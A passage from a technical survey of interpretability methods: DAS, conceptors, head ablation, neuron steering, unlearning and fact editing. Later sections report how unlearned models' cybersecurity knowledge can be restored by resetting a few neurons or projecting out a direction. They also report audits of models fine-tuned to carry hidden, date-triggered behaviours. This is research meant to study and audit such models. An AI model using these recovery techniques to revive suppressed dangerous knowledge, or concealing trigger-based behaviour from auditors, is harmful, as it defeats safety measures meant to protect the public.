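DAS can only find variables that occupy a linear subspace. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an open competition based on MIB in which one team extended DAS with nonlinear functions. The simpler version adds tanh, which maps numbers into the range from −1 to 1. The other also adds a small MLP during training.

| Variable, Llama 3.1 8B | DAS | With tanh | With MLP |
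|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | 75 | 84 | 83 |
| Country of a city | 58 | 70 | 70 |
| Language of a city | 63 | 72 | 72 |

The MLP did not improve on the simpler version here. On the carried 1, the tanh version scored 53 and DAS scored 54, so adding nonlinearity did not strengthen the evidence for that hypothesis.

The gains are hard to interpret because a flexible map might itself compute the variable instead of extracting it from the model. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) tested this on the equality task. With linear maps, IIA fell in later layers, as it had for Geiger and colleagues. With a more powerful nonlinear map, IIA no longer fell, so it no longer gave evidence about where the network holds the variable. A nonlinear result therefore needs the random-weights check, which means training the same map on an untrained network.

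### Steering with conceptors

DAS replaces the part of an activation vector that lies in a subspace, whereas a conceptor rescales the vector by different amounts in different directions. Herbert Jaeger developed conceptors for recurrent neural networks, and *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (2024) describes their use in language models as a "soft projection". An ordinary projection multiplies the vector's component in each direction by 0 or 1, while a conceptor can also use any value in between.

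Let *R* be the average of *xx*ᵀ over activation vectors *x* from texts about a concept. The conceptor is

C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

where *I* is the identity matrix. If the activations have an average squared size of *σ* along one of the principal axes of *R*, then *C* multiplies that axis by

γ = σ / (σ + α⁻²)

The aperture α sets how much of the activation the conceptor keeps along each axis. With α = 1, it keeps 90, 50 and 9 per cent along axes with *σ* = 9, 1 and 0.1. With α = 10, it keeps 99.9, 99 and 91 per cent, so it scales all three almost equally.

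Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, built conceptors for sentiment, political leaning and depression, each from 100 pairs of sentences with opposite positions on the concept. They tested two edits, with strength β:

replacement: x′ = βCx

interpolation: x′ = (1 − β)x + βCx

Each method's win rate is the share of 500 new prompts on which the steered response scored higher on the concept than the unsteered one. For sentiment, the conceptor's win rate was 68 per cent in Gemma 2 2B and 72 per cent in Gemma 2 9B, compared with 56 and 61 per cent for the better of two additive methods. Its advantage on the other two concepts was 2 to 9 percentage points.

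The additive baselines were weaker than usual. One subtracted the average of random sentences from the average of positive and negative examples, instead of using the standard difference in means. For sentiment, this vector pointed towards emotional text in general rather than positive text.

The paper's headline figure for stability covers only interpolation, which produced degenerate text in 13 per cent of conceptor settings, compared with 58 per cent for one of the additive methods. Degenerate text is defined as responses more than twice the normal length. Replacement, which usually steered more strongly, produced degenerate text in 38 per cent of settings, more than the 30 per cent for the other additive method.

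A conceptor can't necessarily achieve everything an additive vector can, even though its subspace contains nearly all of the difference-in-means vector. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues argue from this overlap that it can, but replacement with a positive β multiplies the reading along each principal axis by zero or a positive number, so it can't turn a negative reading into a positive one, as addition can. In a multiple-choice test, the political conceptor raised the probability of left-leaning answers from 0.64 to 0.80 in a model that already leaned left. This result fits an edit that strengthens an existing tendency better than one that pushes the model toward a chosen side.

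The subspace is also large. At an aperture of 10, the Gemma conceptors retained the equivalent of 196 to 198 directions, out of a maximum of 200 set by the number of training sentences. A "sentiment" conceptor this large keeps almost everything in those sentences' activations, including information about their topics and wording. A conceptor built from 200 unrelated sentences would be a suitable matched control.

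Conceptors can be combined without going back to the training texts. NOT *A* is I − A, and *A* AND *B* is (A⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹, which keeps mainly the directions that both let through. One test used 300 multiple-choice questions and conceptors for abortion and LGBTQ rights, whose subspaces overlapped by about half. Combining "abortion" with "NOT LGBTQ rights" raised the average probability of answers about abortion alone from 0.20 to 0.27 and lowered that of answers about LGBTQ rights alone from 0.31 to 0.22. The subspaces for politics and sentiment overlapped by only about a fifth, so there was less for AND to keep. It raised the probability of answers that combined the two from 0.26 to 0.32, but the model didn't choose those answers more often.

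## Using neurons, attention heads and layers

Neurons, attention heads and layers are parts of the architecture, so a researcher can intervene on them without first learning a subspace. But it is hard to know what the intervention has removed or added.

### What each component writes

At each token position, a layer adds the outputs of its heads and its MLP to the stream. Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *COMPASS*, write this as

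x_next = x + W₁a₁ + W₂a₂ + … + W_H a_H + mlp

Here *aₕ* is the weighted average of value vectors that head *h* computes. *Wₕ* is that head's part of the output projection, the matrix that maps *aₕ* to a vector the length of the residual stream. In Llama 2 7B, *aₕ* has 128 numbers and the stream has 4,096, so one head can add any linear combination of 128 directions to the stream, which leaves room for many features.

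The MLP's output is also a sum, with one term for each neuron:

mlp = m₁w₁ + m₂w₂ + …

The activation *mᵢ* changes with the input, but the vector *wᵢ* is fixed, so a neuron can write along only one line. Its vector may still raise the logits of several words. In newer models such as Llama 3.1, the activation is the product of a gate and a second number that can be negative, so a neuron may add its vector on some inputs and subtract it on others.

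"Ablating a layer" can mean setting the layer's attention and MLP outputs to zero or setting the residual stream itself to zero. The first leaves the stream unchanged, so the model skips that layer. The second also erases everything that earlier layers added to the stream.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Suppose a head writes (4, 1) when the subject of a sentence is plural and (4, −1) when it is singular, and both kinds of sentence are equally common. The first component is always 4, and later layers may depend on it as a constant.

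| Ablation | The head's output becomes | What counts as the head's absence |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0) | it writes nothing |
| Mean | (4, 0) | it writes the same thing on every input |
| Resample | (4, 1) or (4, −1), from a random sentence | its output has no connection with the current input |

Zero ablation can make a head seem important when it carries no information about the input. For example, if a head always wrote (4, 0), removing that constant could disrupt later layers. Mean ablation would correctly show no effect for that head.

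Using the mean also has problems. In the table, the head never produces the mean value, (4, 0). The mean also depends on which sentences are averaged. If they were all plural, it would be (4, 1), and the plural signal would survive the ablation.

Resample ablation uses only values that the head produces. But half the draws in this example leave the output unchanged, which dilutes the measured effect, and an output taken from another sentence can bring in unrelated content. Zero ablation suits questions about removing the head entirely. Mean or resample ablation is usually better for testing a claim about the information the head carries.

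### A sound ablation of one attention head

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) works through the conditions for a single-head ablation in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads. The model's task was to read four words, a full stop and the first three words again, then copy the fourth word.

An intervention on a single attention head has to act before the output projection, which mixes the heads together. Suppose head 1 computes the number 3 and head 2 computes 1. The output projection turns these into (3, 3) and (1, −1), which add up to (4, 2) in the residual stream. Removing head 1 should leave (1, −1), and removing head 2 should leave (3, 3). Zeroing the first number of the total gives (0, 2), which matches neither result.

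Huang found this mistake in existing code. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured with the faulty code were almost uncorrelated with the correct ones (r = 0.057), and the faulty and corrected versions shared none of their five most important heads.

The metric must also be able to show the effect of an intervention. GPT-2 small copied the right word 99.5 per cent of the time but solved none of a set of addition problems. Accuracy on addition can't fall any further, and accuracy on copying can stay the same even when the model becomes much less confident. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the right answer, which averaged −0.83 on copying, corresponding to a probability of about 0.44.

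To avoid selecting heads by luck, Huang ranked them on 100 examples and tested the top five on another 100. Ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, which would reduce a probability of 0.44 to 0.29. The average drop was 0.029 for sets of five random heads and 0.051 for sets of random heads from the same layers as the top five. None of 1,000 random sets of either kind matched the top five's average drop, which gives the smallest p-value that 1,000 draws allow.

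These heads might still matter for any task, so Huang subtracted their effect on addition from their effect on copying and compared the difference with the same difference for random heads. Huang then repeated the experiment with more examples.

| GPT-2 small | First run, 200 examples | Rerun, 500 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on copying exceeds matched heads | p = 0.001 | p = 0.001 |
| Effect on copying minus effect on addition | 0.139 | 0.056 |
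| This difference exceeds that of random heads | p = 0.078 | p = 0.274 |

The effect on copying held up, but the evidence that it was specific to copying grew weaker. Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, which all later layers depend on, so general disruption is a plausible explanation. Addition is also a poor comparison task because the model can't add. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, however, the selected heads passed the specificity test (p = 0.001).

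Huang used only zero ablation, so part of the effect may come from giving later layers a value they never received in training. If ablating a head had no effect, the head could still matter, because other heads can compensate for its loss.

### Removing and restoring an effect with several heads

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) combined ablation with a second test. The researchers gave Pythia-410M, a small language model, prompts containing 200 letters, either 50 Bs and 150 Cs or the reverse. The model had to choose between two words, neither of them correct. The counts shifted its preference, and the researchers looked for the attention heads responsible.

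The experiment zeroed a set of heads and measured how much of this shift disappeared. It also replaced the heads' outputs with their averages from the opposite count and measured how much of the shift came back. The replacement is a stricter test because it has to move the output by a predicted amount, whereas zeroing the heads might only disrupt the model.

When all the Bs came first, ablating a single head removed 91 per cent of the shift, and the replacement reproduced 97 per cent. When all the Cs came first, ablating 12 heads removed only 66 per cent. Ablating random sets of heads from the same layers removed 2 to 7 per cent. A set chosen for one order of letters often failed on another, so it would be too broad to call them "the heads that count evidence".

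The heads also mattered outside the artificial prompts. In a task with ordinary sentences, the model read 16 reports and judged which of two states had more support. Ablating eight heads chosen using only letter prompts lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, while ablating matched random sets lowered it by 0.8.

### Choosing heads for steering

Inference-time intervention (ITI), a method from 2023, was an early way to steer through heads. It trains a linear probe on every head's activations, for instance to separate true statements from false ones, and selects the heads whose probes are most accurate. While the model generates text, it changes the output of each selected head to

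a′ = a + ασθ

where *θ* is the probe's direction and *σ* is the standard deviation of the head's readings along it. The strength *α* is therefore in standard deviations, which makes it comparable between heads.

ITI is based on the assumption that heads which separate two classes well are good places to intervene. Dutta and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems, using a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones. Steering the heads that best predicted correctness reduced accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark from 40.8 to 23.6 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B, and from 53.8 to 30.6 per cent in Qwen3-4B.

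Their own method, COMPASS, selects heads by their expected effect on the output:

1. Ask the model for direct answers, record every head's activation at the end of each prompt, and let *θ* be the difference in means between problems it gets right and wrong, scaled to length 1.
2. Compute δ = σWₕθ, the vector that steering head *h* by one standard deviation adds to the stream.
3. Compare how often each token begins a right answer and a wrong one. Multiply these differences, Δp, by the transposed output matrix to get a target direction in the stream, u = W_Uᵀ Δp.
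4. Steer the heads with the largest values of u·δ.

The score estimates how much steering a head would directly favour the first tokens of correct answers, excluding any effect that passes through later layers. On the GSM8K benchmark, COMPASS raised accuracy by 16 percentage points on average across three models, while steering randomly chosen heads gave no reliable benefit.

The name "correctness direction" may be too strong, however. Right answers tended to begin with "To", as in "To find the total…", and wrong ones with a dollar sign. The prompt asked for an answer without an explanation, but steering made the models write a short derivation. The heads may control whether the models work through the problem rather than whether their reasoning is correct.

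In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) studied a setting without this shortcut. They trained a model with 3 million parameters on a number puzzle in which it always writes out its search, including dead ends. By the end of a solution, probes could rank successful attempts above failed ones about 94 per cent of the time. The directions found with probes, difference in means and gradient descent were most stable at attention heads, but none of them consistently improved the model's reasoning. A head can therefore contain a readable signal without being a useful place to steer. The model is tiny, but the result agrees with the ITI scores in the COMPASS experiments.

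### Steering single activation dimensions

A head's output is itself a mixture. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, split it up by writing the product of a matrix *W* and an activation vector *x* as

Wx = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

where *Wᵢ* is now the *i*th column. Changing one number, *xᵢ*, changes how much of one fixed column the model adds.

One experiment compared steering a whole attention head with steering individual dimensions of it, using a head in layer 27 of Llama 2 7B Chat and yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ dataset. Accuracy was 70.5 per cent without steering, 71.6 with ITI and 73.7 with SADI, a later method that also steers whole heads. Steering dimension 84 alone gave 74.5 per cent. Steering four helpful dimensions together raised accuracy further, and adding two harmful ones lowered it.

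Dimension 84 was the best of 32 that Feng and colleagues tried in that head, so its narrow lead over SADI may be partly due to chance. The wide variation among dimensions is stronger evidence than this lead that steering a whole head mixes useful and harmful changes.

These dimensions may not be natural units, because a head's 128 coordinates, like those of the residual stream but unlike neurons, have no special status. Rotating the coordinate system would replace dimension 84 with a different direction.

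Feng and colleagues' full method, AUSteer, scores each dimension by how consistently its activation is higher, or lower, for good responses than for bad ones. It then rescales at most 100 dimensions, changing the most consistent ones the most. On reasoning, mathematics and open-ended writing, they report better results than methods that steer whole heads or layers.

AUSteer also chooses its units by how well they separate classes, the criterion that failed for heads in the COMPASS experiments. It may have failed there because COMPASS used activations from before the answer began, whereas AUSteer compares completed responses. In either case, the separation score can only identify candidates, and a steering test on new examples has to confirm them.

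### The case against neurons and the 2026 replies

Researchers at Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". For example, one neuron in a small model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The researchers decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 SAE latents, and much of the field then adopted this approach.

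In November 2026, two posts by Shone and Dunlap, written in an Anthropic fellowship programme, reopened the question by examining neurons' outputs as well as what activates them. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B responds to questions about both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is plainly polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but it adds "John" in both cases. An automated description of its inputs didn't include that name.

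Another objection was that representations change from layer to layer. When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, most kept roughly the same meaning.

The objection that facts are spread over many neurons was correct. For 15 of 18 facts, removing the fact required changing between 44 and 273 neurons, according to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the posts. These neurons generally represented related concepts. For example, after an intervention on the neurons behind the answer that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges, another Latin American writer.

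Much of this evidence depends on the J-lens, which converts a vector inside the model into the words that vector makes more likely. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that the J-lens averages the effects of small changes over many token positions, some of which add a lot of noise. If the lens misses one of two concepts that a neuron writes, the neuron will appear to write only one. The tests that switched neurons off or moved their outputs are less open to this problem.

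Other work from 2026 also favours neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that explaining a model's computations takes no more neurons than SAE latents. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) zeroed the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in a Qwen model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. A judge model given a short description of a neuron could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

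That Qwen model is a mixture of experts, which runs only some of its MLP neurons on each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss in 23 models. To stay within that limit, the smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9 per cent of its neurons and the largest 21.5 per cent, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. A full account of what a large model computes may therefore involve far more neurons than the Qwen percentage suggests.

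Researchers also disagree about why neurons looked so confusing. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, the image model that supplied much of the early evidence. Cammarata blames the model's architecture and weak interpretability tools, and finds that nearly all neurons in the last layer become interpretable with later architectural improvements. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, another image model, principal components were both more complete and easier to understand than neurons. The answer may well differ between models.

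### Neurons as detectors, steering vectors and audit tools

Shone and Dunlap also tested whether neurons are useful without training. A Claude agent, or a simple similarity search, chose neurons based on the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions of their inputs, and J-lens readings of their outputs. As detectors of harmful text, these neurons generally beat keyword and similarity search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they performed about as well as trained methods.

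As with SAE latents, adding a neuron's output vector everywhere steers the model along a direction, while amplifying the neuron's own activation keeps its dependence on context. Adding the "John" vector everywhere, for example, would push the model towards that name in any text.

Neurons also helped to find behaviour that fine-tuning had hidden. According to 新智元, Claude Opus 5.5 audited 58 models with hidden behaviours, three times with each of three sets of tools. It identified the behaviour in 40 per cent of audits when it saw only the models' outputs, 61 per cent when it could also steer along the directions that fine-tuning had changed most, and 75 per cent when it had neuron readings as well. One model would discuss Israeli food only in 2027, a date that none of the audit prompts mentioned. The neuron readings probably helped because fine-tuning tends to reuse functions that neurons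 acquired in pretraining.

### What unlearning leaves in the model

Unlearning methods train a model to lose dangerous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap tested 23 publicly available models trained this way on WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. Some of the models scored close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing when they had to choose A, B, C or D.

Shone and Dunlap then compared the probability that each model gave to the full text of each answer. Fourteen of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions that the model had answered correctly before unlearning. Some right answers may read more plausibly than the alternatives, so a model that had never learned the material would be a useful comparison.

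The interventions provide stronger evidence. Each model has about 460,000 neurons, and in several models, returning a few dozen neurons to their state before unlearning made some suppressed answers rank first again. The restored neurons probably could not have carried back the missing knowledge for many questions, if a single fact usually takes 44 to 273 neurons.

Some methods had installed something like a trigger, so that cybersecurity text shifted the model's activations along one direction and disrupted the computation. These methods looked the most successful on the standard test. For two of them, K-FADE and CUT, projecting out that direction made the right answer rank first 72–84 per cent of the time, up from 32–47 per cent.

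With four other methods, the answer became the top prediction partway through the layers but was suppressed shortly before the output. In these models, some neurons that are active on all text had become 3 to 50 times stronger, and in one case hundreds of times stronger.

### Locating a fact and editing it

These results bear on an older puzzle about layers. In causal tracing, a researcher adds noise to a subject's name, such as "the Eiffel Tower", until the model no longer gives the right city, then restores the original activations at one layer and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. Large recoveries at certain MLP layers suggested that facts were stored there and that researchers should edit those layers.

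In 2023, Hase and colleagues traced facts, edited the weights of different MLP layers to replace the old answer with a new one, and tested whether the tracing scores predicted which edits worked. The scores were essentially no help in choosing a layer. In one variant of the editing task they were related to success, but the edited layer was still a far better predictor.

Both findings can be true because the residual stream is a sum. Suppose the stored fact adds 3 to the logit of "Paris". An edit in another layer that adds 5 to the logit of "Rome" will change the answer without removing the original 3. Tracing measures where restoring information brings an answer back, whereas an edit only has to outweigh that answer somewhere before the output.

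Optimised edits at random locations can succeed too, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the fact was stored where the researcher edited. In the unlearned models that suppress answers near the output, for example, training changed the answer but left much of the recall intact.

A researcher who only wants to change a model's answer can choose the layer by trying edits and testing them on new prompts. Deleting a fact from the model is harder. In a 2024 experiment that 新智元 describes, Deeb and Roger took models that had undergone unlearning and fine-tuned them on some of the facts they were supposed to have lost. Accuracy returned to 88 per cent of its original level on other facts, which the models couldn't have inferred from the first set.

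## Checking that the effect belongs to the model

Researchers can edit a fact successfully in a layer that doesn't store it. Similarly, an interchange along a learned direction can change a model's output through neurons that the model doesn't normally use for the task. Because the output matches the prediction, the researcher may wrongly conclude that the direction carries the variable under study. This risk is greatest for units that an optimiser chose because they change the output, such as the subspaces that distributed alignment search (DAS) finds.

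### A three-neuron example

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) illustrated the problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a small network that copies its input *x* to its output. Its three neurons have the activations (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is twice the second activation plus the third.

The third neuron carries the signal. The first also varies with the input, but it isn't connected to the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected. They call the second neuron dormant because it could change the output but is zero on every input.

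Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, which gives activations of (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping the third neuron gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. An interchange along (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves the third neuron unchanged. The two activations differ by 4/√2 along this direction, so the edit adds (2, 2, 0) and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1, which is also 5.

The direction picks up the difference between the two inputs from the first neuron and writes half of it to the second neuron, whose connection to the output doubles it. The edit gives the right output for every pair of inputs, so testing it on new ones wouldn't expose the problem, which is that the second neuron is always zero in a normal run.

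### A measured case in GPT-2

A transformer's MLP layers have plenty of room for such directions. An MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on the output.

Makelov and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", which the model completes with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to choose the other name. An earlier study had found that the layer 8 MLP, between these two groups of heads, contributes little. DAS nevertheless found a direction in it that affects the answer.

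The researchers swapped activations between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. They measured how far the logit difference between the right and wrong names fell, and how often the model switched to the wrong name.

| Part swapped | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer 8 MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, minus its part with no effect on the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
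| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, minus its part that the main name-copying heads don't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The learned direction had a large effect, but most of that effect depended on a part of the direction that can't affect the output by itself. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after they replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, so finding such a direction is not evidence of anything the layer learned.

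The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in the same test. It also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction the name-copying heads are most sensitive to. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend running DAS on the residual stream, which all earlier updates at a position must pass through, and checking the result with evidence other than the final output.

A similar mechanism may explain why fact edits succeed in so many layers. Makelov and colleagues closely reproduced the effect of ROME, a common editing method, in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL by intervening along one direction in an MLP. When they removed the part of that direction that has no effect on the output, the edits almost entirely stopped working.

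### The reply from the developers of DAS

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the word "illusion". It argues that activations naturally vary along directions that don't affect later layers, so even a good direction will usually have a part with no effect on the output.

Their example is the third neuron of the small network. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). An interchange along the full direction raises the output from 1 to 5, while one using only the second part raises it to 1.8, so 20 per cent of the effect remains. By this test, the neuron would also count as an illusion, even though it carries the signal.

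This result depends on the length of the remaining part, which is only about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues describe patching along the line it spans, which means rescaling it to length 1. The interchange then has its full effect. But the direction through the dormant neuron also passes the rescaled test, and without rescaling, that direction keeps 40 per cent of its effect, more than the third neuron does. In this network, neither version of the test can identify the direction that carries the signal.

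Wu and colleagues also think the effect measured in GPT-2 is too weak to need explaining. The model gets 91.6 per cent of the sentences right, so they read a direction that changes 4.2 per cent of answers as a failure to find any structure. The logit difference can halve with almost no change in behaviour, as when the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. However, GPT-2's average logit difference on this task is about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 for the right name. A fall of 46.7 per cent would reduce those odds to roughly 6 to 1, and three components with effects of this size could change the answer.

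Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to a separate experiment in which DAS changed the facts that a model recalled. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction could succeed by overfitting.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the layer 8 MLP carries hardly any information about the order of the names. Makelov and colleagues find that the learned direction does separate the two orders, but mainly through the part of it that doesn't affect the output. The two groups also disagree about how to interpret a direction that can change the answer anyway. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case as a discovery about the network's latent causal structure. Makelov and colleagues accept that an MLP could contain two subspaces whose effects normally cancel out, but they think it implausible that this happens in every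 MLP between two components that communicate. The disagreement doesn't affect a claim that the direction can control the output, but a researcher who claims that the model uses the direction has to explain why swapping the whole MLP doesn't have the same effect.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

Another oddity in the GPT-2 results is that the learned direction in the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues consider faithful to the model, has a larger effect than the whole activation vector. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how this can happen.

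Let Δ be the source activation vector minus the base one, and let *w* be the gradient of the output measure with respect to the activations. To first order, meaning that the output responds linearly to the change, the effects are

whole vector: w·Δ

one unit direction *d*: (w·d)(d·Δ)

If a set of directions at right angles to each other covers the whole space, their separate effects add up to *w*·Δ. One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others together have a negative effect. Take w = (2, 0) and Δ = (1, 2):

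| Part swapped | Change in activations | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | (1, 2) | 2 |
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | 2 |
| Second coordinate | (0, 2) | 0 |
| Best direction, (0.85, 0.53) | (1.62, 1.00) | 3.24 |
| Direction at right angles to it, (−0.53, 0.85) | (−0.62, 1.00) | −1.24 |

Only the first coordinate affects the output, and the two inputs differ by 1 in that coordinate. Swapping the component along the best direction changes the first coordinate by 1.62, because it converts part of the difference in the second coordinate into a change in the first. Swapping the rest of the vector as well would reduce that change by 0.62.

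For a single pair of inputs, the best direction lies halfway between the directions of *w* and Δ, and its effect is

½(w·Δ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖) = ½(2 + 2√5) ≈ 3.24

Swapping along the best direction has the same effect as swapping the whole vector only when *w* and Δ point the same way. If they are at right angles, swapping the whole vector has no effect, but swapping along the best direction still does. This happens, for example, with a direction that combines a disconnected part and a dormant one.

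Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the excess in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, on tasks such as verb agreement and sentiment. They first looked at the last layer's output at the last token. Swapping the whole vector there gives exactly the total effect of changing the input, because the model's prediction depends only on that vector.

They trained single directions with DAS and its usual cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the probability of the source input's answer rises. The effect exceeded the total effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and each model's median was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the total effect. They then started from the same initial directions but minimised the squared difference between each pair's effect and its total effect, which brought the effects to a median of 3 per cent from the total effect.

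A second feature that opposed the target could also have made the whole vector's effect look small. In the original agreement tasks, for example, the paired sentences differed in their nouns as well as in grammatical number. Tanyel and Ayvaz built pairs that differed only in number, and the DAS effect still exceeded the total effect in all 84 cases.

They also mapped locations inside six small models, where swapping one activation vector normally produces only part of the total effect. DAS trained with cross-entropy produced a larger effect than swapping the whole vector at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. Training DAS to match the total effect left most of this excess, but training it to match the effect of swapping the whole vector at the same location removed most of it.

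The model may not use the second direction, because an objective that rewards an effect tends to produce it. But the comparison shows that the size of a learned effect depends heavily on the objective, so a larger effect isn't stronger evidence about the model.

### A reporting check for learned effects

A matched random direction doesn't test for this problem, because it lacks the optimisation that creates the excess. Tanyel and Ayvaz instead recommend comparing every learned effect with a swap of the whole activation vector at the same location:

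1. Measure the effect of the whole vector, either alone or as its added contribution when swapped together with one other part of the sentence at the same layer, whichever is larger.
2. Report the learned effect divided by this number. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective.
3. If the whole vector has no detectable positive effect but the learned direction does, don't treat the direction's effect as evidence that the model uses this location.

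In each case, the researcher also repeats the learned intervention with later attention patterns fixed at their values from the base run, because a learned direction can make the last token attend to a position that otherwise gets little of its attention. The whole check takes at most five runs of the model per test pair.

The table shows the results of applying it to Qwen2.5-0.5B with a film review that begins "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it". Effects are multiples of the total effect.

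| Location | Learned direction | Whole vector | Ratio | Learned effect lost with attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 17% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 89% |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | none | 88% |
| Last token, last layer | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 0% |

The model passes much more of the sentiment through "sweet" at layer 8 than through "cherished" at layer 10. Without the check, "cherished" would look more important, even though the learned direction there works mainly by redirecting attention.

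The check measures only the size of an effect. In the three-neuron network, the direction through the dormant neuron has exactly the same effect as the whole vector, so that direction would pass with a ratio of 1. The residual stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful would show an excess, at 1.14. A researcher who claims that the model uses a direction also needs evidence about which components write to it and which read from it.

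Swapping the whole vector is also a poor standard when other information has to stay the same. In the MIB benchmark's questions about cities, for example, the intervention should change one attribute, such as the continent, without changing the others. DAS can be more accurate than swapping the whole vector here because it is more selective, so its higher accuracy isn't necessarily evidence that the effect comes from DAS rather than the model.

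### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS allows only linear maps between activations and the variables of an algorithm. Without such a restriction, successful interchange interventions provide almost no evidence about the model. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that for any network and any algorithm, some map aligns the two perfectly, under fairly weak assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs produce different activations and that, for every possible output, some activation vector produces it.

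Informally, a flexible enough map can identify the input from the network's activations and compute the algorithm's variables itself. After a swap, it can produce whatever activations make the network give the predicted output, so the network contributes little more than a distinct code for each input.

The experiments support this. On the task with Mary and John, nonlinear maps reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy in language models with random weights. They also aligned the algorithm with the smallest Pythia models, which can't do the task.

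As training progressed, however, simpler maps were enough for perfect accuracy. The complexity of the map may therefore reveal something about a model even when the accuracy doesn't. But there is no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. The theorem doesn't apply if the search is restricted to linear maps, but the inflated effects that Tanyel and Ayvaz found can still occur, since they need only a single direction.

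### Activations that no input would produce

In the three-neuron network, the edit gives the dormant neuron a value it never has on any input. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that various common interventions push activations outside their natural distribution. This is harmless if the change doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate hidden pathways. The paper proposes penalising divergence along causally relevant dimensions during training. This reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, but only in simple settings, and the paper does not settle how to distinguish harmless from harmful divergence.

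In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether landing far from natural activations is reason enough to distrust an intervention. They planted hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt and became active only when an intervention pushed later activations beyond their usual range. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off to see which successful interventions had depended on them.

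Distance from natural activations did not reliably identify successes that came through a planted pathway. Liu and Chen scored each measure by the probability that it ranked a success through a planted pathway above a genuine one, so guessing gives 0.5. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which means that successes through the planted pathways tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine ones.

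Liu and Chen got better results with a test further downstream. They reran each intervention while keeping later MLP neurons within the ranges they have in normal runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, it scored 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models.

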